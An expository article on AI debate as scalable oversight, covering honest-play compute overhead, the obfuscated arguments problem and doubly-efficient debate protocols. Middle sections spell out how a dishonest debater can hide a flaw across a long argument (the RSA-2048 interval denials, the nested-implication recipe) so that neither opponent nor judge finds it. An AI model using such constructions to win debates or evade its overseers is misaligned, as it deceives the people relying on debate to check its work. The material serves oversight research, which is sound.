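# Extra computational cost of honest play in debate-style oversight

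## Debate as an oversight game and what honest play costs

Debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue before a judge, typically a human with limited time, and the judge's decision determines their reward. The wider problem is called scalable oversight. Training needs someone to grade the AI's answers, and the grades become unreliable when the work is too long or too hard for the grader to follow. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, working at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who could never have found an answer might still recognize which of two experts had been shown to be wrong.

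Whether debate works as oversight depends partly on computation. If a false argument takes a minute to write and a year to expose, most false arguments will go unexposed, and training will reward the system that writes them.

### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, two players see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favor the player who said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither profits from helping the other hide a mistake. The players may give the same answer, so neither has to lie, and Irving and colleagues believed that the best equilibrium would consist of two honest players. Most later protocols fix the roles, so that one player, called Alice by convention,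 makes and defends a claim, and the other, Bob, contests it.

Training relies on self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, as the program AlphaZero did at Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good, but can let two copies finish the game and then count the score. Self-play also gives both players the same network. This matters because debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, as *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out. The 2018 paper's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which is supposed to give the truthful system an advantage. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in one setting and fail in another.

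The only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" gave some support to the claim that honest play wins. Two players argued over which digit a picture showed, revealing one pixel per turn to an image classifier that acted as judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the players chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. But the honest player was given the correct digit, and both players ran the same amount of search before each move. The experiment therefore tested about as favorable a case for honesty as one could set up, in which the players have equal compute and the honest player needs none to find the answer.

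Theorists replace the human with an oracle, a box that answers any yes-or-no question but whose workings nobody can inspect. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) let both the players and the judge consult it. A player's query represents the model using its training to predict what a person would say, while a judge's query represents asking an actual person. Only the judge's queries use human time, so one can count human judgment and machine computation separately.

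### Splitting a claim until a human can judge it

A debate has to reduce a long argument to a point that a person can settle, and the standard method is recursive decomposition. Alice splits her claim into q sub-claims and gives an answer to each. A fixed rule, which both players accept in advance, combines these answers into a verdict on the main claim. The rule may require every sub-claim to hold, or only a majority. In the original form of the game, Bob then picks a sub-claim that he says is false, Alice splits that one, and so on for d levels, until a single question to the judge decides the debate. The full tree of sub-claims has q<sup>d</sup> endpoints, or a million with ten sub-claims per split and six levels, and a debate visits only one of them.

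Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime counting. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below a number x with n binary digits. Alice states the count up to x and the count up to x/2, which together fix the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Bob identifies a half with a false count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about n rounds one number remains, which the judge tests for primality. If x has 200 binary digits, the range holds around 10<sup>60</sup> candidates, but the judge does only a couple of hundred additions and subtractions and one primality test.

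### What it means for honesty to win

A successful debate protocol has two properties. Completeness means that Alice wins if her claim is true and she plays honestly, whatever Bob tries. Soundness means that Bob wins if Alice's claim is false and he plays honestly, whatever Alice tries. Because human judgment is noisy, Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) define both properties in terms of probabilities. Alice's chance of convincing the judge must be at least some number c above one half when her claim is true and she is honest, and at most some number s below one half when it is false and Bob is honest. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between these two probabilities.

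This kind of guarantee, which holds against every opponent, makes honesty a dominant strategy: the best one whatever the other side does. Some protocols offer only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other sees it and chooses the best reply. If Alice commits first, soundness means only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may be different for each strategy. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call the Stackelberg guarantee much weaker and consider dominant strategies a far more stable and tractable target for training.

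The choice of equilibrium also affects how much computation the players need, because studying an opponent takes computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) constructs Bob's reply by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. In such a protocol, Bob's computation is naturally a multiple of Alice's.

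### A theorem about players with unlimited computation

The best-known result about debate is Irving and colleagues' proof that, with a suitable judge who needs only polynomial time, optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory (bounded by some fixed power of the question's length), however long the computation takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and the simulation of a physical process for exponentially many steps, provided that a description of its state stays small.

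A judge working alone can settle only problems that a quick procedure can solve. If one AI proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can also settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a quick procedure can verify. Each further round of reply and counter-reply adds a level to this hierarchy. The proof uses a textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be written as a question about a game between two players, Alice and Bob. The question is whether Alice has a first move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further move, and so on, until a quick final test succeeds. The judge runs that test. Alice has a winning strategy if the true answer is yes, and Bob has one if it is no.

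The theorem assumes optimal play, with arbitrary computational power for the players and limits only on the judge. In the prime-counting game, the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps for a number of n binary digits, or about 10<sup>30</sup> steps when n is 200. The theorem therefore establishes that honesty wins when the players' computation is unlimited, but not how much computation honesty requires. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

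In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano noted that their own extension of the result to NEXP, a still larger class, had also needed unlimited players. They concluded that when the honest player is limited, one can essentially trust only the conclusions that player has the resources to verify. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to Bob's role. The 2018 protocol requires him to determine which sub-claim is false, which can take far more computation than Alice needed to write the sub-claims.

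The players may need a lot of computation even when the judge reads very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits a judge has to read. For a computation written as a circuit of s logic gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob gives the address of one whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the judge reads the address and three values. With a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The model again assumes that the players have unlimited computing power, but a real Bob might have to go through all million gates to find the bad one.

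### Finding, defending and refuting

"Honest play" covers three tasks: finding the right answer, defending it to the judge, and refuting an opponent's false answer. These may require very different amounts of computation.

In the prime-counting game, finding the answer and defending it take fairly close amounts of computation. Finding it takes one very computationally intensive count. To defend it, Alice needs another count for each new midpoint, perhaps two hundred in all, and Bob needs about as many to refute a false answer. A factor of two hundred is unpleasant but small compared with 10<sup>30</sup>.

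Defending an answer can take much more work than finding it when the player knows the answer in a way the judge cannot follow. Barnes and Christiano saw this with human experts, who are often right to be 90% confident in an answer but could not, in reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, describes the same problem in terms of step counts. A model may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem quickly, while the version in steps a human can judge is polynomially longer. If the longer version grows as the square of the shorter, a million steps for the model become a trillion for the argument.

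Refuting a claim can also take a lot of computation, because Bob has to search an argument written by his opponent, Alice. He may know that the claim is false and still have no feasible way to find the faulty step. If Alice cannot find it either, researchers call the argument obfuscated.

### Two measures of honest overhead

Honest overhead is the compute an honest player needs to win, divided by a stated comparison. The literature uses two comparisons:

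- overhead against direct solution = honest player's compute ÷ compute needed to solve the problem without a debate
- overhead against the opponent = honest player's compute ÷ dishonest player's compute

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras uses the first comparison, and requires that the honest side use little more compute than it would need to solve the problem alone. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) instead compares the honest player with the dishonest one, because in earlier recursive protocols the honest player might need exponentially more compute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, also compares the two debaters, and requires that Bob need at most a polynomial factor more compute than Alice. This standard is loose, because it would allow a factor that grows as the square of the problem's length,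 which would leave Bob far short of the compute he needs if he had only as much as Alice.

The two measures can give conflicting results for the same protocol. For example, in a setting described in the prover-estimator paper, Alice submits a code change and Bob reviews it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the change has 1,000 functions and Alice claims all of them are correct. Bob wins if he names a faulty function and the judge, looking at that function alone, agrees. Checking one function takes a player one unit of compute.

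Suppose one of 1,000 functions contains a bug. Alice wrote the change hastily, using 10 units of computation, and does not know where the bug is. Bob may have to check all 1,000 functions to find it, at one unit each. Checking the change without a debate would take the same work, so Bob's overhead is 1 relative to solving the problem directly, which looks ideal, but 100 relative to Alice's work. If training allows Bob only 100 units, still ten times what Alice used, he will find the bug one time in ten, and Alice will win the other nine times by confidently defending her hasty code.

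Bob's overhead changes if two of the figures are different, even with the same rules and the same bug. In this version, Bob has seen so much bad code that he can tell, using 5 units, that the change is broken, but the judge will not accept a hunch. Alice has used 1,000 units to make the code convoluted. Bob still has to check up to 1,000 functions before he can name the faulty one, so his overhead is now 200 relative to direct solution and 1 relative to his opponent.

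Overhead relative to solving the problem directly matters to a developer deciding whether to use debate at all. Irving and colleagues worried that if playing the game took more capacity than knowing the answer, systems trained by debate would be weaker than their rivals and fewer people would use them. Overhead relative to the opponent matters during training. Two copies of one model compete with similar amounts of computation, and training is likely to find whichever way of winning needs less.

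Bob needs 1,000 units of computation because the rules require him to name the faulty function and because one fault among a thousand makes the whole claim false. He might need less under a different rule, or if the claim could still be true despite a few faults. The 2018 theorem leaves open which rules and problems let the honest side win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, or as solving the problem directly would take.

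## Why a false argument can be cheap to make and expensive to refute

In the code-review example, Bob could find the bug by checking 1,000 functions. Recursive decomposition makes the search grow much faster than the work of arguing. If each split produces ten sub-claims and the debate runs for twenty levels, Alice writes only 200 sub-claims, but Bob may have to search 10<sup>20</sup> endpoints for the flaw.

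In such a debate, Alice defends a claim that Bob knows is false. She splits it into sub-claims that together imply it, so at least one of them must be false, but she has chosen them so that neither player knows which. Bob has to guess which one to challenge. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a true sub-claim, which Alice can defend honestly from then on. If he guesses right, she splits the false sub-claim in the same way and he has to guess again. After enough rounds, the judge almost always faces a small, true statement and decides for Alice.

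Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving and others had already worried that optimal play might be computationally infeasible. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language could often create such situations on purpose.

### Denying that a number has factors

For example, suppose Alice claims that the number RSA-2048, which we will call N, is prime. N has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes.

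Bob can tell almost at once that she is wrong. One test raises some smaller number a to the power N − 1 and takes the remainder after division by N. If N is prime, the remainder is always 1, so any other remainder proves that N is composite. The calculation takes a few thousand multiplications and does not reveal the factors.

Alice argues that a composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. She divides the range up to √N into q intervals and denies, for each, that it contains a factor. A product of two different primes has exactly one prime factor below its square root, so exactly one of her q denials is false. She places the boundaries so that, as far as either player can tell, the factor is equally likely to lie in any of the intervals. (In Barnes and Christiano's version there are two intervals, above and below some number X.)

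Bob picks an interval, Alice divides it into q smaller ones, and they continue for d levels. If Bob picks at random, he has a 1/q chance of keeping the factor in his interval at each level, so he reaches the flaw with probability 1/q<sup>d</sup>. With ten intervals per level, that is one in 1,000 after three levels and one in a million after six. For RSA-2048, it takes about 309 levels to shrink the intervals to single numbers, each of which the judge can test with one division. By then, Bob's chance is about one in 10<sup>309</sup>, and Alice has written around 3,000 short denials.

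To win for certain, Bob has to know at every level which interval contains the factor. Any method for picking the right interval every time would also find the factor itself, so refuting Alice reliably means factoring N, which is hard enough that RSA encryption relies on it. Alice has not factored N either, but her argument doesn't require it. Bob's overhead is therefore enormous on both measures introduced earlier, since solving the problem directly took him a moment and Alice's argument took her little longer.

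The trick depends on N being large. If N had only 12 digits, Bob would still have about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the factor by guessing, but he could ignore the debate and divide N by every prime below a million, of which there are fewer than 80,000.

### A recipe for other claims

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in formal logic that works for any false statement F. Alice picks a proposition A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and claims both A and "A implies F". Because F is false, "A implies F" is true exactly when A is false, so exactly one of her two claims is false.

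She defends each half with the help of another uncertain proposition, B for the first and C for the second. This gives four statements, and the truth of A, B and C determines which one is false:

| A | B | C | The one false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | B ⇒ A |
| false | false | either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | either | true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | either | false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

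If A, B and C are independent coin tosses as far as the players know, each statement has a 25% chance of being the false one. Another level reduces this to 12.5%, and after twenty levels it is about one in a million. Bob can trace the flaw if he can settle A, then B or C, and so on down the levels. Alice therefore needs propositions that neither of them can settle in the time available, and these are usually easy to find.

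The ordinary-language recipe is less precise. Alice looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. It has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantive enough to support her answer once granted. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected many false premises she is allowed to assume, which make it easy to derive a false conclusion.

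### Physics debates between people

The problem came out of experiments at OpenAI in which people stood in for AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, early 2020) describes the first rounds, from the second half of 2019. Two people who understood a physics question well, some of them team members and others contractors, debated it before a judge who knew much less physics. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

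Most questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One problem is to predict what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

Workers from an online labor market judged the first debates, in which debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. Many of these judges rushed. The team then brought in smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters for about an hour, but the debates still did not work reliably. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered the discussion away from their weak points.

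To stop this, the team divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters stated a few short claims and objected to each other's, and one disputed objection became the whole subject of the next round. Ambiguity then became the main problem. "The displacement of the iceberg" could include or exclude the air bubble, and a dishonest debater would switch meanings depending on which step was attacked. Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when the opponent made a statement. The copy has no information about later rounds, so it cannot adapt its definitions to them. Since nobody can copy a human debater, they approximated this with rules for going back to an earlier round, and proposed another version using teammates.

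These fixes helped, but they did not solve the problem of arguments too big for either debater to understand. In an early case, Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes believed that without friction it had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side could apply Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and conclude that one jet would go farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step failed.

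In 2020 the team tightened its selection of judges, requiring them to answer five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Large arguments still caused trouble. Barnes and Christiano wrote out full trees of dishonest sub-claims for problems about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every node, and at the early forks they could not tell which half of the tree contained it. As far as they could tell, they could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying.

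This evidence comes from a small group working on a handful of questions. Barnes and Christiano reported no win rates. In reply to a reader's question, they said they had not systematically shown the trees to other experts to see whether they could spot the flaw. The experiments show that capable people got stuck in this way, but not how often that would happen to other experts or in other subjects.

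### What the judge sees

A long argument with a hidden flaw is dangerous because honest arguments can look the same. The honest trees that Barnes and Christiano laid out for comparison were also long and fragile. Two had reached around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded. At the endpoint where the debaters disagreed most, one was almost 100% sure of a statement and the other was 96% sure. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a small point of physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought unreasonable to expect.

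In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says a flaw is very unlikely, and another who says there is probably one somewhere. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If a dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of picking the flawed one. The other 99% of the time, every step the judge checks is correct, just as in an honest argument.

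The judge therefore needs a default for arguments that nobody has refuted. Under the OpenAI rules, the judge treated them as correct, which destroys soundness because the judge then accepts obfuscated arguments. Treating them as incorrect destroys completeness, because a dishonest Bob can defeat any long, true argument by claiming that it contains a mistake he cannot locate.

### What the dishonest side needs

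Alice needs many places to spread her error over, and the prime-counting game from the previous section shows how little she then has to hide in each. Suppose both players know the true count for a large range but can only estimate the counts for its parts, and Alice overstates the total by k. Barnes and colleagues describe how she can add about k/2 to her estimate for each half. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is wrong, so he picks one at random, and Alice splits that half's excess the same way. By the time they reach a range small enough to count exactly, her figure for it is probably right. If k is about 1,000, the average excess left after 30 halvings is about one millionth.

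She also needs a verdict that depends on very few of these places. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and its conclusion stays correct unless at least 100 of them are false. If the conclusion is false, at least 100 steps must be false, and Bob can expect to find one within about ten random checks. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search or robust enough to stay correct despite a few flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

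Alice does not need to know where the error in her argument is, and she does better if she does not. Bob is a copy of the same model, so he has a good chance of predicting any flaw she planted deliberately. Cross-examination also fails when Alice does not know where the error is, because she cannot reveal it.

### Too many falsehoods is a different problem

Brandolini's law, also called the bullshit asymmetry principle, is a popular saying that refuting nonsense takes far more energy than producing it. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI-written research papers, which might overwhelm the people who check them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar warning from the mathematician Henry Cohn, who said in September 2026 that people who publish AI-generated solutions without verifying them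 shift substantial work onto the research community.

If someone makes 500 false statements and each takes ten minutes to refute, correcting them all takes more than 80 hours. Anyone could do it, so the only difficulty is the volume. In a debate, Bob doesn't have to correct them all, because the rules let him pick one statement and win by refuting it in ten minutes. Adding more false statements only makes it easier for him to pick one. An obfuscated argument contains as few false statements as possible, and Bob cannot find one to refute.

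### Objections and replies

Bob could attack the form of Alice's argument instead of its content, and Barnes and Christiano expect this to work in the factoring example. There, Bob can support his position with a proof that the primality test is valid, and he might convince the judge that an error in this proof would be much easier to find than a factor of N. The failure to find an error would then be evidence for Bob's proof, but the failure to find a factor would not be evidence for Alice's argument.

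The researchers could not find such a difference in the physics debates. Like a dishonest argument, an honest one is often long, depends on every step, and does not follow the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, because experts have to put their intuition into steps for the judge. One reader suggested holding a further debate about whether the argument was of the suspicious type. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the expert's grounds would be something like having solved many physics problems and feeling that this approach makes things messy. Such a feeling can't be broken into the steps that a debate examines.

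Bob might also test whether Alice can do what her argument requires. In the factoring case, he can multiply two primes of his choosing and give the product to a copy of Alice who has not seen the debate. If she denies that there is a factor in the interval where he put one, he can prove her wrong. But she can reply that she does not know, which need not discredit her claim about the original number unless Bob can show that the two numbers are equally hard to factor. The method also requires problems that are easy to set with a known solution. Some problems are not, such as finding an input for which a cryptographic hash function outputs only zeros, which is about as hard for the setter as for the solver.

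A more hopeful view is that obfuscation works only for special problems. Factoring is unusual because a search finds nothing until it finds the answer. When the task is to find a good route or a cheap design, more effort usually brings gradual improvement, and a Bob with somewhat more compute can beat Alice's proposal by producing a better one. In many subjects it may also be hard to spread a falsehood thinly across an argument without soon contradicting something well known. The physics trees are moderate evidence against this view, because nothing marks icebergs or trains as special in the way factoring is, but outside experts did not systematically search the trees for flaws. Barnes and Christiano also raise the possibility that machine learning systems could construct such arguments better than people can, so even a failure by human debaters to produce them would not be very reassuring.

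Finally, one could assume that every bad argument has a defect that somebody could explain. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* builds a version of debate on this assumption, which it sums up as "defeaters have defeaters", where a defeater is an explanation of what is wrong with a proposal or an argument. A player scores 1 point for an apparently decisive objection and loses 2 if the opponent's next objection defeats it, so honest players would rather concede than bluff. The essay estimates that training moves toward honesty under these scores only if lying is more than twice as hard as telling the truth.

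The assumption may well be true and still not help Bob. The defect in Alice's argument about N is explainable, since it is the factor, and a judge could confirm it with one division, but Bob would struggle to find it. If he can say only that one of her denials must be false, the judge may find this unconvincing and give him nothing. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* acknowledges that lying goes unpunished when refutation is so hard that opponents mostly do not attempt it.

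Later protocols change the rules instead of relying on Bob to find the flaw. Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step, and prover-estimator debate has Bob give probabilities instead of naming the flaw.

### How well language models refute wrong solutions

Researchers usually find that checking a solution is easier than producing one, as *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. The best-known contrary result comes from Sinha and colleagues' benchmark, REFUTE. It contains 324 incorrect programs that people submitted to programming contests in 2024 and early 2025. The model receives the problem and the incorrect program, and must produce a valid input on which the program gives a wrong answer. A computer checks the result by running a correct program on the same input.

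The best models of early 2025 broke fewer than 9% of the programs when they were not given a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini broke 8.9%, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. Giving it a correct solution raised its score only to 9.3%, and another strong model, DeepSeek-R1, did slightly worse with the solution than without. The models given a solution were in Bob's position, because they had the right answer but usually could not say where the wrong one failed.

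REFUTE probably exaggerates the gap between solving and refuting. Sinha and colleagues estimated the 48% from ratings rather than measuring it. They also selected for subtle bugs, favoring programs that had passed every official test before a human found a counterexample and discarding those that random inputs could break within a minute. The models rarely tried searching for counterexamples. DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from around 3% with ordinary prompting to 15.1% when the researchers told it to generate random inputs and compare the program's outputs with those of a correct solution. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of search with an agent that runs the suspect program on small probes before designing a larger attack. They still describe breaking a program as often "no easier than solving the original problem itself".

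Newer models do considerably better, at least on undergraduate mathematics. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, made false conjectures by removing one condition from a true theorem. Six commercial models from the DeepSeek and Gemini families found a valid counterexample on the first attempt for 42% to 58% of the 201 test conjectures. These results are not directly comparable with those from REFUTE, because the tasks differ and a missing condition suggests where to look for a counterexample.

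Zouak and colleagues also found that training a model to refute can make it reject true claims. When they trained a small model only on successful counterexamples, the share of true theorems that it recognized as true fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only counterexamples that passed a computer check raised the figure to 66%. A Bob trained only on successful counterexamples would attack honest claims as readily as false ones.

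Nie and colleagues measured separately how hard it is to find an error and to recognize one. They had a model judge research-level proofs either as a whole or one proposed error at a time, and scored its judgments on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on single proposed errors. This supports debate's assumption that a weak judge can rule on a flaw once someone has pointed it out, and it suggests that most of the effort goes into finding the flaw.

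Finding ordinary mistakes can take fairly little computation. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on proofs of olympiad problems. On a measure that averages accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs, the weakest small model scored 76.6% and the best frontier model 87.7%. A mid-sized open model found 108 of 140 errors with the strictest single instruction, and all but a few with twelve differently worded instructions. Twelve passes over a proof add little computation. But instructions tuned to find errors also led the model to reject many correct proofs, up to 37% with some instructions.

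The errors in these experiments were accidental mistakes by programmers and models, and no opponent was trying to hide them. Every item in REFUTE had a flaw that somebody had already exposed, so the benchmark cannot contain an obfuscated argument. The success rates also leave out the compute spent on each wrong solution, so they do not measure the honest overhead.

A flaw in an argument does not always overturn its conclusion. Nie and colleagues ran their system on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. In each preprint, the system found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed and that human experts then confirmed. The main conclusions of all 11 still held after corrections. If Bob could win by naming any faulty step, Alice would have lost all 11 debates while defending true results.

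## Doubly-efficient debate, which writes out every step

An obfuscated argument depends on Alice's freedom to split her claim however she likes, including into sub-claims that nobody knows how to settle. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove this freedom by having everyone agree, before the debate starts, on a program M whose output answers the question. Alice claims that M outputs "yes" on the given input, and Bob disputes it. Every sub-claim is then about what M does at a particular step, which Bob can find out by running M.

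A "program" here can be a list of instructions in ordinary English, and some steps can call for human judgment. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions might be to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment, so that step is a query to the oracle.

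### A time limit for the honest player only

The definition requires the honest player to run within time P<sub>time</sub> and the judge within time V<sub>time</sub>, and it lets the judge ask the oracle at most q questions. Completeness and soundness mean the same as before, but the honest player now has to achieve them within P<sub>time</sub>, even against an opponent with unlimited time.

A protocol is doubly efficient when both the honest player and the judge need little computation. P<sub>time</sub> may grow only polynomially with the length of the question. The judge's time may grow only linearly with the lengths of the question and of an oracle query, and q should ideally not grow at all. The 2018 theorem put no limit on the honest player's computation, so it allowed protocols in which the honest player can win only by searching through every possible solution.

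Brown-Cohen and colleagues present the definition as a formal version of the wish that it should be "easier to tell the truth than to lie". The definition is strong because a liar with a billion times the honest player's compute still loses more often than not. But it doesn't set a minimum amount of compute for lying. A losing lie might take almost no work to write while the honest reply takes the full P<sub>time</sub>, so the honest player's overhead relative to the opponent would be large. The guarantee also no longer holds if training gives the honest player less than P<sub>time</sub>. And it establishes only that a winning honest strategy exists, which training still has to find.

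### Halving the computation

The simplest protocol, in Theorem 5.1, resembles the prime-counting game. Suppose M takes T steps and uses S bits of memory. A configuration is a snapshot of the computation at one moment, including everything in memory and the program's current position. Alice states the configuration halfway through the run. If her final answer is false, M cannot get from the start to her configuration or from her configuration to that answer. Bob says which half is false, Alice states the configuration in the middle of that half, and they repeat this. When T is one million, 20 halvings leave two configurations a single step apart. The judge checks that step, asking the oracle one question if it involves human judgment.

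To choose a half, Bob runs M from the start of the disputed stretch to its midpoint and compares the result with Alice's snapshot. If they differ, the first half contains an error; otherwise, the error must be in the second half. This takes him half a million steps in the first round, a quarter of a million in the second, and fewer than a million in total. An honest Alice needs to run M only once, keeping a record.

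The theorem gives the honest player's time as O(T log T), where the O means that constant factors are left out. The logarithm comes from keeping track of positions. Recording a position among a million places takes 20 bits, so simulating one step can take about 20 elementary operations, and a million steps can take about 20 million. The judge's time is O(S log T), because the judge reads every snapshot. If the program uses 100,000 bits of memory, the judge reads 20 snapshots, or two million bits, to settle one step.

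### Writing out the whole transcript

Cross-examination removes most of that reading. Barnes and Christiano had used it to stop debaters from changing their definitions partway through. In the doubly-efficient version, the players and the judge can question independent copies of either debater, and the judge can read selected parts of the debate. Making such a copy of a language model only requires removing the earlier messages from its context.

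The protocol in Theorem 5.3 has three moves:

1. Alice writes out the full transcript of M, with one entry for each of the T steps.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the entries that this step depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the step, with at most one oracle query. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

To find a wrong step, Bob runs M himself and compares his transcript with Alice's. The first entry where they differ must be a wrong step, since the earlier entries are correct. If Alice's final answer is false, such an entry must exist. A correct transcript contains no wrong step for a dishonest Bob to name.

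The honest player's time is again O(T log T). The judge's time falls to O(l log T), where l is the length of an oracle query. With 1,000-bit queries and a million steps, the judge reads up to 1,000 addresses of 20 bits each, or about 20,000 bits instead of two million.

Writing out every step also sets a minimum on the computation Alice needs to lie. Even an invented transcript has T entries, so she spends at least T steps writing it. Bob's work is at most about log T times as much, whatever she writes. The halving protocol has no such minimum, because Alice states only 20 snapshots. Under the transcript rule, to deny that RSA-2048 has a factor, she would have to write out more than 10<sup>308</sup> trial divisions, which she could never finish.

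The drawback is that an honest Alice can't make a single mistake. Bob wins by naming any wrong step, even one that doesn't affect the conclusion, like the errors in the mathematical preprints that Nie and colleagues checked. If Alice makes one random mistake per million steps on average, a million-step transcript will be free of mistakes only about 37% of the time, so she will lose most debates of that length even when she defends the truth. The theorem excludes this by assuming that honest players execute every step correctly and predict human answers accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may attribute too much power to AI systems, and leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

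### How little the judge needs to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, defines a problem's debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits the judge must read. The paper's bound of log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates comes from the same three moves as the transcript protocol, with gates in place of program steps.

They also give a protocol with a much shorter debate, in which the judge reads at most one bit more than the depth of the circuit, which is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Suppose Alice claims that the circuit outputs 1. If the last gate is an OR gate, at least one of its inputs must be 1, and Alice points to it. If it is an AND gate, both inputs must be 1, and Bob points to one that he says is 0. The debaters then move to the gate that feeds this input and repeat until they reach a single bit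 of the original question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one pointer per level, plus that last bit.

For a circuit with 1,000 inputs, a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge in the short debate reads up to 1,001 bits, and the players together write about 1,000. In the transcript version, the judge reads about 23 bits, but Alice writes a million. This cuts the judge's reading by a factor of about 40 but makes the debate 1,000 times longer. Neither version reduces the players' computation, because an honest player has to know the gates' values to point to the right wire, and that can mean evaluating all million gates.

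The debaters can take over the judge's own reasoning in the same way. If the judge's rule for picking a winner is a circuit of m gates, Alice can write out all of its values too and let Bob name a wrong one, so the judge reads only log₂ m + 3 bits. Using this method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. Little more can be saved, because if the answer can depend on every bit of the question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a question of a million bits. A judge who reads at random and may err a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

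Drucker's earlier paper, *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, describes debates in which the judge inspects only a constant number of bits and the whole debate is not much longer than the size of the circuit that defines it. The bits inspected are bits of the debate, whereas debate query complexity also counts bits of the question.

Debate query complexity leaves out the players' computation, because its debaters are assumed to have unlimited computing power. This assumption matters little for a circuit of a million gates, which any computer can evaluate. But for PSPACE problems in general, the honest player may need exponential time to work out perfect play, even though the judge reads only a few dozen bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound holds when debaters have limited computation.

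### Noisy human judgment

People disagree about questions such as whether a study's flaws are clear. Theorem 6.2 therefore treats a human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person, who says "yes" with some probability. M's answer can then vary from run to run, and the theorem covers programs that give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time.

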